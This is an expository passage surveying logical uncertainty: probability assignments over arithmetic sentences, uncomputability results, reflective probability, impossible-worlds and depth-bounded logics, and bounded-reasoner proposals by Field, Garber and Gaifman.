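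Simple hypotheses have an advantage because short sentences tend to be drawn early. Any sentence consistent with T has positive probability, because it could be drawn first. When T is PA, this includes "PA is inconsistent", so Demski's distribution violates the Gaifman condition. It gives probability 1 to each statement that a particular number does not code a contradiction in PA, but less than 1 to the statement that no number does.

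*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version, by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which draws programs that print sentences instead of drawing the sentences themselves. A single draw can then supply infinitely many axioms, such as all of PA's induction axioms. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues that this version does not predict observations as well as Solomonoff's method does, but acknowledges a gap in the proof.

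### Why no program can calculate them

Each construction includes a step that no program can carry out. Hutter and colleagues' construction requires knowing which sentences have suitable models, and they acknowledge that even the tree is "not an algorithm", because no program can decide in general whether a set of choices is consistent. Demski's third step has the same problem. Gaifman's construction can start from values that are easy to calculate, but each additional layer of quantifiers requires another limit.

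However an agent's probabilities are constructed, no program can calculate them even to within 1/4 if the agent is coherent and certain of PA. As in the proof of Tennenbaum's theorem, the reason is that no program can separate the programs that answer "yes" when run on their own text from those that answer "no". For each program, consider the sentence "this program answers 'yes' when run on its own text". PA proves the sentence if the program answers "yes" and refutes it if the program answers "no", so the agent gives it probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If we could calculate these probabilities to within 1/4, we could separate the two kinds of program by checking whether each result was above 1/2.

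Making the agent less sure of the axioms does not help either. The argument needs only the seven basic axioms of arithmetic. Even if the agent were only 1 per cent sure of those, we could still calculate its probabilities conditional on them and use these to sort the programs.

A program can still approximate Demski's distribution by making a series of guesses that converge on the right probability. It looks for contradictions among the drawn sentences for a limited time, calculates provisional probabilities, and revises them as it searches further. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that some probability functions that respect logical deduction can be computed in this limited sense. But it calls them "wholly unsatisfying" without further guarantees, because they provide no definite information at any finite stage. An agent that must bet now knows that its guesses will eventually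 get close to the right probability, but it doesn't know whether its current guess is close.

If the probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition and the agent is certain of PA, no algorithm can even produce guesses that converge to them. Such an agent assigns probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Converging guesses would therefore give an arithmetical definition of arithmetical truth, and no such definition exists.

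### Sawin and Demski's theorem

One could require the Gaifman condition only for Π1 sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and not for harder ones. If the conjecture is true, a long search will find more and more even numbers that satisfy it and no exceptions, so it seems reasonable that an agent's confidence in it should approach 1.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in July 2013 that this has a cost. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that if an agent's confidence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1, and its probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences. One can prove a version of this with the diagonal lemma from the following assumptions, where P_n(φ) is the agent's probability for φ at stage n:

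- A program calculates P_n(φ) for every n and φ.
- The probabilities become coherent over time. If PA proves that A implies B, then any amount by which P_n(A) exceeds P_n(B) shrinks to 0, and P_n(A) + P_n(not-A) approaches 1.
- P_n(φ) approaches 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to the Π2 statement "for every k and N, there is a stage n after N at which P_n(D) is below 1/k".

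1. Suppose D is false. Then for some particular k and N, P_n(D) is at least 1/k at every stage after N.
2. That is a true Π1 claim, so the agent's confidence in it approaches 1.
3. PA proves that the claim implies not-D. So P_n(not-D) also approaches 1, and P_n(D) approaches 0.
4. But P_n(D) never falls below 1/k after stage N, which is a contradiction. So D is true.

Since D is true, its probability falls below every positive threshold infinitely many times, so if it converges, it converges to 0. Yet for each k and N, the claim that a suitable stage exists is a true Σ1 sentence, which PA proves, so the agent's confidence in each instance of D approaches 1. This is the same pattern as the hidden exception, but here the weight on a strange model comes from the agent believing true Π1 sentences, not from anyone putting it there deliberately.

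If the agent's probabilities must also converge on every sentence to a coherent limit, the assumptions contradict each other. A program that can consult a device for answering halting questions uses only finitely many of the device's answers before it finishes. Each answer is either "this halts", which PA can prove, or "this never halts", which is a true Π1 sentence. The agent's limiting probabilities would therefore be right about every "yes" or "no" that such a program gives. But a program with the device could also calculate those limits to any accuracy, and so separate the programs that answer "yes" from those that answer "no". The usual argument shows that this is impossible even with the device.

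So an agent whose probabilities converge to a coherent distribution must give some true Π1 sentences a probability below 1. Demski's distribution does this with the consistency of PA, and the limit of logical induction does something similar, but neither gives probability 0 to any true sentence. This looks like the better trade-off, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure of a truth can still act on it sensibly, whereas one that gives it probability 0 will bet against it at any odds.

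### A probability that describes itself

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetic sentences. An agent that reasons about its own beliefs seems to face a similar problem, because it could form a sentence equivalent to "I give this sentence a probability below 1/2". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this problem, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

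They add a symbol to the language, here written Prob, that is meant to stand for the agent's own probability function P. Ideally, the agent would know its own probabilities exactly. They ask for slightly less: for any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

So if the agent gives φ probability 0.7, it is certain that it gives φ a probability between 0.69 and 0.71, or between any other two fractions, one below 0.7 and one above. It need not be certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

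Now let L be a sentence that is equivalent to "Prob(L) < 1/2".

- If P(L) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain that Prob(L) < 1/2. That is equivalent to L, so P(L) would be 1.
- If P(L) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that Prob(L) > 1/2. That implies not-L, so P(L) would be 0.
- So P(L) is exactly 1/2.

The agent is certain that Prob(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 1/2, but it is only half sure that Prob(L) is below 1/2. If it knew its own probabilities exactly, it would be certain that Prob(L) = 1/2, so it would reject L and P(L) would be 0. The small allowance for error prevents this contradiction.

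The agent gives probability 1/2 to models in which Prob(L) is less than 1/2 by an amount smaller than every positive ordinary fraction. These models must be non-standard. The agent again violates the Gaifman condition, because it gives probability 1 to "Prob(L) is greater than 1/2 − 1/n" for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but only 1/2 to the claim that this is true for every n.

The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A coherent distribution Q over the extended language describes a coherent distribution P correctly if Q assigns probability 1 to a < Prob(φ) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. Every P has at least one such Q, because one can take a model of the original theory and interpret Prob as P. A mixture of two such distributions also describes P correctly. The theorem then implies that some distribution describes itself correctly, provided that correct description is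 preserved under limits. This condition requires the strict inequalities. If a sequence of distributions converges to P and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the probabilities they assign to φ eventually lie there too. With "at most" in place of "less than", those probabilities could approach the boundary from outside and never satisfy the inequalities.

MIRI announced that the framework seems to give the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. But Prob describes what the agent believes, and the theorem does not ensure that those beliefs are true of the ordinary numbers. The fixed-point argument also gives no method for finding the distribution, and because the distribution is coherent, no program could compute it for an agent certain of PA.

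## Can semantic consequence be weakened to fit a limited reasoner?

An agent whose probabilities are weights on the models of PA cannot doubt a theorem of PA. To doubt it, the agent would have to give some weight to situations in which PA's axioms hold but the theorem is false. Such situations are logically impossible, but in 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed using them anyway.

On the standard account, which Hintikka founded, an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, where a world is a complete way things might be. If A implies B, then B is true in every possible world where A is true, so anyone who believes A also believes B. One way to avoid this result is to add impossible worlds. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, quote Hintikka's description of these as worlds that "look possible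 and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives". With these added, someone can believe PA's axioms and leave Goldbach's conjecture open even if PA proves it, because the axioms are true in all the worlds they have not ruled out and the conjecture is false in some of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* lists several definitions of an impossible world, including a way things could not have been and a world where the laws of logic fail. A world in which water is not H2O fits the first definition but not the second. A theory of logical uncertainty needs worlds of the second kind whose contradictions are hard to notice.

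### Urn models

Veikko Rantala described worlds like this in 1975. Jago explains in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that Rantala treats a model's objects as balls in an urn. Each "every" or "some" nested inside another is a further draw. In a classical model the urn's contents never change, but Rantala allows a mechanism to change them between draws.

The sentence "some barber shaves exactly the people who do not shave themselves" is a contradiction, because such a barber would shave himself if and only if he didn't. But noticing this takes two draws, one to pick the barber and another to pick him again as one of the people. Suppose a town contains only two people, Bob and Alice. Bob is a barber, Alice does not shave herself, and Bob shaves Alice.

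1. The urn contains Bob and Alice, and we draw Bob.
2. Before the second draw, the mechanism leaves only Alice in the urn.
3. Bob shaves Alice and she does not shave herself, so Bob meets the condition for everyone we can now draw. The sentence is true in this model.

The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another, which is 2 for the barber sentence. A model is d-invariant if the urn stays the same for at least the first d draws. Hintikka used d to measure logical competence. An agent with competence 1 can leave open whether the barber exists, but an agent with competence 2 considers only 2-invariant models, and the barber sentence is false in all of them.

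Agents that reason with d-invariant models are less limited than they seem, because no program can determine, for every d, which sentences an agent of competence d accepts. Every first-order sentence has some depth, and among sentences of depth d or less, the same ones are valid in d-invariant models as in classical models. Such a program would therefore let us test any sentence for validity by finding its depth and checking whether an agent of that competence accepts it. Church and Turing proved that no such test exists.

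Jago raises two other objections. First, sentences without quantifiers have depth 0, so every agent in this account is a perfect propositional reasoner. It would be certain that 11 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 10, and equally certain for 10,001 pigeons and 10,000 holes. Second, a single number is a poor measure of competence. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow far more complex arguments about it than about anything else, and may still miss a corollary with fewer nested quantifiers.

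### Depth-bounded logics

The logician Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues developed a semantics that limits propositional reasoning itself. A state of information can leave some sentences neither true nor false, and "true" means that the agent actually has the information. "A or B" can therefore be true when neither A nor B is, as when someone knows that one of two keys opens a door but not which.

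A state must still respect the immediate connections between sentences. For example, if "A or B" is true and A is false, then B must be true. Likewise, B must be true if A and "if A then B" are both true. A conclusion follows at depth 0 if it is true in every such state that makes the premises true.

Greater depths allow suppositions. A conclusion follows at depth k if, for some sentence X, it follows at depth k − 1 both from the premises plus X and from the premises plus not-X. In the usual version, X must occur in the premises or the conclusion.

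For an inference that needs depth 1, take a whole number n. Let A be "n is even", B be "n is odd" and C be "n² + n is even". The premises are:

- A or B;
- if A then C;
- if B then C.

C does not follow at depth 0. The first premise, "A or B", gives nothing new until the agent learns that one of the two is false. The other premises, "if A then C" and "if B then C", give nothing new until the agent learns that the "if" part is true or that C is false. A state can therefore make all three premises true and leave A, B and C undetermined. At depth 1, the agent supposes that A is true, and the second premise gives C. It then supposes that A is false, so the first premise gives B and the third gives C. C is true in both cases, so it follows.

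The number of checks can grow quickly with depth. If there are m sentences the agent could suppose, each with two cases, a problem at one depth becomes at most 2m problems at the depth below. Depth k therefore needs at most (2m)^k checks at depth 0, each of which is fast. With 20 sentences, the limit is 40 checks at depth 1, 1,600 at depth 2 and about 100 million at depth 5. For any fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With no limit on k, the agent can suppose a value for every variable in turn. This amounts to writing out the truth table, so the agent recovers all of classical propositional logic.

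This makes doubt about the pigeonhole principle possible. Take an agent that only makes suppositions of the form "pigeon i is in hole j". A refutation at depth k splits into at most 2^k cases, each with a short derivation, and one can rewrite it as a resolution proof of similar size. The shortest resolution proofs of the principle grow exponentially with the number of holes, so k must grow at least in proportion to that number. Such an agent with a fixed k will fail to establish the principle once there are enough holes.

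### Hintikka's normal forms

Urn models and depth-bounded logics determine which possibilities an agent may leave open, but not how probable it should consider each one. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang 2019) assigns probabilities using another of Hintikka's ideas, the distributive normal form, which expresses a first-order sentence as a list of alternatives. Each alternative describes a kind of world by the kinds of object that exist in it.

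If the only predicate is "red", there are two kinds of object and four descriptions at depth 1: both kinds exist, only red objects exist, only non-red objects exist, or nothing exists. "Something is red" is equivalent to "the first or second description is true". At depth 2, the description of each object also includes what further objects exist in relation to it.

A simple check of wording catches some contradictory descriptions, such as one in which Bob exists but nobody matching Bob appears in the list of people related to him. Others fail the check only after one expands them to a greater depth. Hintikka proved that, at some depth, every expansion of a contradictory description fails the check, but no program can calculate that depth in advance. He regarded the contradictory descriptions that still pass as impossible possible worlds.

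Huang starts with a total weight of 1 and divides each description's weight among the more detailed descriptions at the next depth. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the descriptions in its normal form. This tree of descriptions resembles the one Hutter and colleagues used, except that contradictory descriptions can keep their weight until the agent refutes them. The agent then divides the refuted descriptions' weight among the nearest surviving ones in proportion to their current weights. If three descriptions have weight 1/3 each and the agent refutes one, the other two rise to 1/2 each.

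Logically equivalent sentences can therefore have different probabilities. Suppose D and E are different descriptions at the same depth, both contradictory, and the agent has refuted neither. "D" and "D and E" are equivalent because both are contradictions. The agent can give D a positive probability. But different descriptions at the same depth exclude each other, so the normal form of "D and E" contains no descriptions and its probability is 0.

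If the agent gives positive weight to every description that passes the check, and keeps removing those that fail, its weights converge to a limit in which all contradictory descriptions have weight 0. In that limit the agent is logically omniscient, and no program can calculate its probabilities.

Even before the limit, the probabilities of φ and not-φ add to 1, and "φ and ψ" is never more probable than φ. These rules also make the agent a perfect propositional reasoner. If a sentence is true in every row of its truth table, its normal form contains every description, so it has probability 1. Jago's first objection to urn models applies here too.

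The method is also impossibly expensive. Suppose the language has a single relation, "<".

1. A second object y can relate to a first object x in 8 ways, depending on whether x < y, whether y < x and whether y < y.
2. A kind of object x is fixed by whether x < x and by which of the 8 kinds of y exist. That gives 2 × 2^8 = 512 kinds.
3. A description of the world says which of the 512 kinds exist, so there are 2^512 descriptions, or about 10^154.

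That is only depth 2, and at depth 3 the number of descriptions is 2 raised to a power with about ten billion digits. Huang presents the method as a thought experiment and suggests treating some properties as indistinguishable to save space, which would leave the agent unable to prove some theorems.

*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) proposes basing the weights on both proofs and examples. If a time-limited theorem prover refutes a sentence, the agent's belief in it is 0. Otherwise, the belief is 1 − f/(n + c), where n is the number of models the agent knows, f is the number of those in which the sentence is false, and c is a small positive constant. For example, if the agent knows nine groups, six of them commutative, and c is 1, its belief in "multiplication commutes" is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The constant keeps the belief above 0 even if the sentence is false in every known model.

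These numbers need not add up correctly, so Huang uses them only as proportions for dividing each description's weight. One proof can eliminate many descriptions at once, whereas a model can confirm only one at each depth. But the number of descriptions stays the same, and the agent's probabilities now depend on which examples it happens to know.

### Bjerring's dilemma

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about subtly impossible situations but rejected suppositions that led fairly directly to blatant impossibilities. He said he did not understand the distinction. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, makes the distinction precise by calling a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a rule produces a sentence and its negation. A sentence's length is a poor guide to whether it is blatantly inconsistent. "A and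 A and A and not-A" is blatantly inconsistent however many times A is repeated. Goldbach's conjecture is short, but neither it nor its negation is blatantly inconsistent.

Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds can meet all of these conditions:

- some of the worlds are impossible;
- every world settles every sentence, by containing either it or its negation;
- no world is blatantly inconsistent.

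Suppose a world contains A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and not-C. Deriving a contradiction from these takes two steps, so they are only subtly inconsistent. But the world must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation, and either one makes it blatantly inconsistent. If it contains "if B then C", then B gives C in one step, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, then A gives "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts the negation.

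The same thing happens with longer derivations. If a contradiction can be derived from what a world contains, then either the world contains every line of the derivation, including the contradiction, or there is a first line that it leaves out. In the second case, the world contains the negation of that line along with all the earlier lines, from which the missing line follows in a single step.

Bjerring and Skipper show that letting worlds leave some sentences unsettled is not enough. Suppose that each world contains whatever follows in one step from its contents. Then it contains each successive line of any derivation from them, including the conclusion, so it contains the hard consequences as well as the easy ones. If worlds need not contain any of these one-step consequences, an agent can believe "A and B" without believing A, and the model no longer describes reasoning.

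The same choice arises for probabilities. If every world contains everything that follows from its contents, every logical truth has probability 1. If a world can be any set of sentences, any assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 is allowed, even one that gives "A and B" probability 0.9 and A probability 0.1. We can produce any such assignment by building a world at random, including each sentence independently with its assigned probability.

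*Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott, 2019) raises the further difficulty that, under weak assumptions about the worlds, most propositions constructed from them are in an important sense inexpressible. With ordinary worlds, for example, "not-A" picks out exactly the worlds where A is not true. This fails once some worlds contain both A and not-A, or neither.

Depth-bounded logics avoid the collapse because their depth-0 rules are incomplete, so a state can contain everything that follows by those rules without containing all of its classical consequences. A program can quickly find everything that follows at depth 0 within a given finite list of sentences. Bjerring and Skipper's general objection to weaker logics, that an agent with limited resources cannot draw all the consequences of its beliefs in those logics either, therefore has little force against depth 0. At higher depths,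 combining inferences can increase the depth required. Two depth-1 inferences in a row may require depth 2, so the agent cannot reach a distant conclusion through a chain of easy steps without exceeding its limit.

### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper also discuss a reply that Jago developed in later work. Jago accepts that any agent that isn't omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of its beliefs, but holds that it is always indeterminate which one, so no one can correctly accuse the agent of missing any particular one. This may suit ordinary talk about belief, but it helps less when an agent has to price a bet on a particular sentence.

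Their own solution redefines competence. A competent agent need not already believe the easy consequences of its beliefs, as long as it can quickly come to believe any of them. For example, someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, may not have thought about the streets, but will say "yes" at once when asked whether they are wet.

To express this, Bjerring and Skipper write ⟨n⟩Bq for "the agent believes q after some n steps of reasoning". They allow impossible worlds to break any law of logic. For an ordinary sentence q, ⟨n⟩Bq is true if q follows within n steps from the contents of each world the agent has not ruled out. If an agent can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, where the last step infers q from the other two sentences. With n = 0, the agent draws no conclusions. With a complete set of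 rules and no limit on n, it can reach every consequence of its beliefs.

*Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki, 2017) develops one system of this kind with impossible worlds and another that treats reasoning steps as transitions between worlds. In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021), each step also uses cognitive resources, and the agent can continue only while it has enough left. This is more realistic than counting steps, because people find some rules harder to apply than others.

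Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave the rules and the number of steps open. The worlds are arbitrary sets of sentences, so all the logical constraints come from the rules.

Jago makes a similar objection to a 1988 proposal by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which starts with a logically omniscient agent and counts only beliefs that pass an "awareness" filter. One suggestion was that an agent is aware of exactly the sentences whose truth it could determine within a time limit. Jago replies that if the filter determines which inferences the agent's beliefs conform to, one might as well define belief directly by the time limit and do without possible worlds.

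## Can probabilities answer only to proofs within reach?

Several philosophers have tied an agent's probabilities to the proofs it has found, or could find with the means it has. They first have to decide which entailments an agent is at fault for ignoring. If they count all entailments, the agent must be logically omniscient, but if they count only those it has recognised, it can avoid fault by not reasoning at all.

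### Which entailments must an agent respect?

In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) doubted that logic gives any direct rule for belief. Logic is about which sentences imply which, whereas reasoning is a way of changing one's beliefs, often by giving some up. Someone who believes p and "if p then q", and then notices that q is absurd, should probably drop one of the two beliefs instead of accepting q. Nor should people believe everything they could infer, since storing the fact that either 7 is prime or pigs can fly would waste memory. Harman also thought that people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs, but have no time to work out the best repair, should sometimes leave it in place and try to avoid drawing conclusions from it.

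The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes a case closer to logical uncertainty. Someone believes the axioms of PA, which imply a surprising claim that interests them, but the claim's shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If "ought" implies "can", this person has no obligation to believe the claim on the grounds that it follows from the axioms.

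Field (2009), in *What Is the Normative Role of Logic?*, keeps a connection between logic and rational belief by making two changes. He replaces belief with degrees of belief, and he considers only obvious entailments. If A1, ..., An together obviously entail B, then an agent's probabilities should satisfy

P(B) ≥ P(A1) + ... + P(An) − (n − 1).

Under Field's constraint, an agent's doubt about the conclusion B should be no larger than the sum of its doubts about the premises, where doubt is one minus probability. If there are two premises and the agent gives each probability 0.9, its doubts add up to 0.2, so it should give B a probability of at least 0.8.

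An agent that finds B absurd can satisfy the constraint by lowering its probability for a premise, which deals with Harman's first worry. The constraint also lets authors admit that they make mistakes. A historian who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 claims in a book may still be nearly certain that at least one is wrong, because the constraint only requires the probability that all 100 are true to be at least 100 × 0.99 − 99 = 0. The constraint is stricter in mathematics when the premises are axioms with probability 1, because there are no doubts to add up and every obvious consequence must also have probability 1.

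Field limits the constraint to obvious entailments because missing the others can be reasonable. Giuseppe Peano showed that a continuous curve can pass through every point of a square. Before then, any sensible person would have thought this impossible. That belief was inconsistent with what mathematicians already accepted about sets, but Field calls it eminently rational.

John MacFarlane objected to counting only the entailments an agent knows about, because then the less logic we know, "the freer we are to believe whatever we please". People study logic partly to find out what they should have believed all along. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, counts both MacFarlane and Field among those who have tried to defend the traditional view of logic against Harman. Field's compromise is that an agent should respect obvious entailments even if it has missed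 them.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "obvious", and Field thinks there is no general answer, since it depends on who is being assessed and who is assessing. As an alternative, he suggests listing some simple rules and applying the constraint to one use of a rule at a time, whenever the premises and conclusion are all in question.

Counting the steps in a proof would not work instead, because a short proof can be hard to find. Early set theory assumed that every condition determines a set. Bertrand Russell refuted this in a few lines by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. Every step is easy for someone who has thought of that set, and Field attributes the long delay in finding the refutation to the difficulty of thinking of it.

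Harman also objected to using probabilities at all. A complete probability function covers every combination of true and false claims, and thirty separate claims have 2^30 combinations, which is over a billion. Field responds that an agent need only store constraints, such as "the probability of heads is at least 1/2", and add to them as it thinks. When it proves a theorem, it adds the constraint that the theorem has probability 1. When it finds that its constraints conflict, it adjusts them. Field admits that this is only a gesture towards a theory.

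### Hacking's possibilities and Garber's new sentences

Ian Hacking had made a more radical proposal in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), that a claim stays possible for an agent until the agent has proved its negation. The probability axioms then apply to what is possible in this sense. An agent must give a claim probability 0 once it has refuted the claim, but not merely because a refutation exists. Someone who pays 20 cents for a dollar ticket on a number they have failed to factorise is not inconsistent, because a win is still possible for them. Finishing the calculation removes that possibility, much as an observation would.

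MacFarlane's objection applies fully here. An agent that has never noticed that "A and B" implies A could consider "A and B" more probable than A. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent probabilities under Hacking's proposal. Hacking could reply that actual people notice such implications at once, but then the standard depends on facts about human attention, which would be different for a different agent.

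Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal keeps the axioms and enlarges the language. For sentences A and B, he adds a new sentence, "A implies B", and treats it as a unit with no internal structure, so the rest of the agent's logic does not connect it to A or B. He gives it some of its meaning by requiring the agent to be certain that if A and "A implies B" are both true, B is also true.

Suppose an agent is certain of its axioms, A, and gives probability 0.3 to "A implies φ" and 0.6 to "A implies not-φ". φ is true in the first case and false in the second, and the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the axioms don't settle φ. The probability of φ must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.4. The agent can be certain of its axioms and unsure of what they imply without breaking any rule of probability, and when it learns that A implies φ, it updates on this as it would on any other evidence. Garber hoped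 to explain cases like Mercury's orbit this way.

This has two problems. The agent must still be a perfect propositional reasoner, as in urn models, and Garber's requirement alone barely constrains implication. It even allows the agent to give "A implies A" probability 0.3. One can add further requirements, but each assumes that the agent already knows another piece of logic, and enough of them would make the agent omniscient again. Seidenfeld and colleagues object more broadly that the gaps in a real person's reasoning need not match any boundary that logicians find convenient.

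### Gaifman's finite sets

Haim Gaifman addressed the problem of limited reasoners in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His approach is easiest to understand by comparison with a simpler one that doesn't work.

The simpler approach is to limit the length of proofs. Suppose an agent's probabilities must respect every entailment that has a proof of at most 100 lines. Suppose also that B follows from A in 60 lines and C follows from B in another 60, but the shortest proof of C from A has 120. The probabilities must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C), so they must also satisfy P(A) ≤ P(C), even though the proof of C from A is over the limit.

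The problem extends to proofs far over the limit. Take a proof of any length that starts from the conjunction of the axioms it uses, and consider the conjunction of its first k lines, for each k. If the agent has a rule for extracting any part of a conjunction, it can derive each of these conjunctions from the previous one in a few lines. The probability cannot fall from one to the next, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must be certain of the theorem. A limit of 100 lines, or even ten, therefore brings back logical omniscience. Bjerring and Skipper's argument about impossible worlds works in the same way.

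Gaifman instead limits which sentences a proof may contain. He fixes a finite set of sentences, and the agent may use proofs of any length as long as every line belongs to the set. If B is in the set, the proof from A to B and the proof from B to C combine into a single proof that also stays within the set, so C is within reach of A. If B is not in the set, the agent has no probability for B and cannot use it to connect A to C.

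This also keeps the work finite. A proof never needs to repeat a line, so if the set has 1,000 sentences, no proof needs more than 1,000 lines. To find everything provable inside the set, a program can mark the axioms, then repeatedly mark each sentence that follows by one rule from sentences already marked, and stop when there are no more to mark.

Gaifman's four conditions on probability are in substance the usual ones, with "provable" replaced by "provable inside the set":

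- every probability is at least 0;
- a sentence that is provable inside the set has probability 1;
- if B is provable from A inside the set, B is at least as probable as A, so sentences that are provable from each other are equally probable;
- if A and B are provably incompatible inside the set, and "A or B" belongs to it, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B).

The resulting structure is a fragment of the one used in ordinary probability, where provably equivalent sentences count as a single item and any two items can be joined by "and" or "or". In Gaifman's version, the joined sentence may lie outside the set, and then the operation has no result. Two sentences that are equivalent in PA can also remain separate items with different probabilities, because proving them equivalent requires a sentence outside the set.

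An agent whose set leaves out the lines of Cole's multiplication can therefore give Mersenne's claim a probability of 1 in 5 and still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic. If it adds those lines to its set, it has to lower the probability to 0. For this agent, thinking harder means moving to a larger set. What the agent can prove within a given set also depends on its rules of proof, as the example of the pigeonhole principle showed.

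Field's restriction to sentences that are "in question" has much the same effect as Gaifman's set. Both let an agent ignore a chain of easy steps because it has never considered the sentences in the middle. Gaifman's version has the advantage of being exact. But both constrain the agent's probabilities very loosely, so an agent can be coherent within a small set and still guess badly. For example, if the set contains no calculation of the digits of π, an agent can meet all four conditions while giving probability 0.99 to each of a hundred far-off digits being a 7.

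### Ten tests for a prime

Gaifman gives an example in which sensible probabilities are available. Someone draws a whole number n at random between 2^100 and 2^1000. Most numbers in this range have about 300 digits, far too many for trying divisors one at a time. A quicker test uses a second number b, chosen at random below n. If n is prime, the test is always negative, meaning it finds no sign of a divisor. If n is composite, the test is positive for at least three quarters of the possible choices of b. The person runs the test ten times with independent choices of b, and all ten results are negative. How sure should they be that n is prime?

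The chance that a composite number passes ten tests is at most 4^−10, or about one in a million. The probability of error is a different quantity. It is the chance that n is composite given that it has passed ten tests, and it also depends on how common primes are. Primes make up about 1 in 693 numbers near 2^1000 and are more common among smaller numbers, so it is safe to start with a probability of at least 1/1000 that n is prime.

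Now imagine drawing a million numbers and testing each of them ten times. At least 1,000 will be primes, and all of those will get through. At most 999,000 will be composite, and on average fewer than one of those will get through. So about 1 in 1,050 of the survivors is composite, at worst. As a calculation,

P(prime given ten negative tests) ≥ 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 4^−10) ≈ 0.99905,

which is just above 1 − 2^−10. The possible error is about a thousand times larger than 4^−10. It could be larger still. If the numbers came from a source in which only one in a billion was prime, then for each prime that got through, as many as 950 composites might get through as well, and ten negative tests would be poor evidence.

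This use of probability is slightly odd, because once b has been chosen, the result of the test is a fact of arithmetic, just like whether n is prime, and a logically omniscient agent would know both. The random draws of n and b give a limited agent a reason for its probabilities, because it cannot tell this n from the others it might have drawn. If someone hands the agent a number, such as 2^400 − 593, no random draw supports the figure of 1/1000. The agent has to decide that it may treat the number as typical of its size, and neither the axioms of arithmetic nor Gaifman's four conditions settle whether it may.

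Gaifman also argues that an agent should weigh the cost of computing as it weighs the cost of an experiment. L. J. Savage complained in 1967 that, under the standard theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must work out the digit first, even if the work costs more than the prize. The same theory lets people decline an experiment that is too expensive. But calculations and experiments both take time and equipment, have results that the agent cannot foresee, and may change what it ought to do, so there seems to be little reason to treat only calculations as free.

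The primality tests show how such a price would work. Suppose that wrongly treating a composite number as prime would cost $1,000. On the least favourable figures, the expected loss after ten negative tests is about 95 cents. An eleventh test would catch three quarters of the remaining composites, so it is worth about 71 cents. A complete proof that n is prime would remove the remaining doubt, so it is worth at most 95 cents. If the computing for the proof costs a dollar, the agent should do without it.

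### Measuring incoherence instead

Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all try to make logical uncertainty coherent by weakening or rearranging the rules of probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the rules, concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and ask how incoherent it is. An agent that rounds its probabilities to ten decimal places and one that rounds them to two may both be open to a Dutch book, but the first is surely less incoherent.

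Their measure divides the loss that an opponent can guarantee by the amount at risk. Suppose a bookmaker will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for three tickets. Each ticket is worth a dollar if its claim is true, and exactly one of the three claims is true. The bookmaker pays $1.50 for all three and gets back $1, a sure loss of 50 cents. The most the bookmaker can lose on each ticket is its price, so the total at risk is $1.50 and the rate of loss is 1/3.

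One can also measure the opponent's gain against what the opponent risks. By this measure, the opponent does better selling only the first two tickets. The bookmaker pays $1.30 for them and gets back at most $1, so the opponent is sure to gain at least 30 cents. The opponent risks 40 cents on one ticket and 30 cents on the other, so the rate of gain is 30/70, or 3/7.

These prices could meet all of Gaifman's conditions if the agent's set did not include the proof that the three claims exclude one another. Unlike his conditions, the measure therefore distinguishes an agent whose ignorance exposes it to a large sure loss from one exposed to a small sure loss by its ignorance.

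Seidenfeld and colleagues also show that an incoherent agent has reason to keep using the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose an agent gives three exclusive and exhaustive possibilities the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Someone offers it a bet on the third against the first, with the money returned if the second is true. If the agent calculates its price as a coherent reasoner would, it gets 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.29, and adding this price does not increase its rate of loss.

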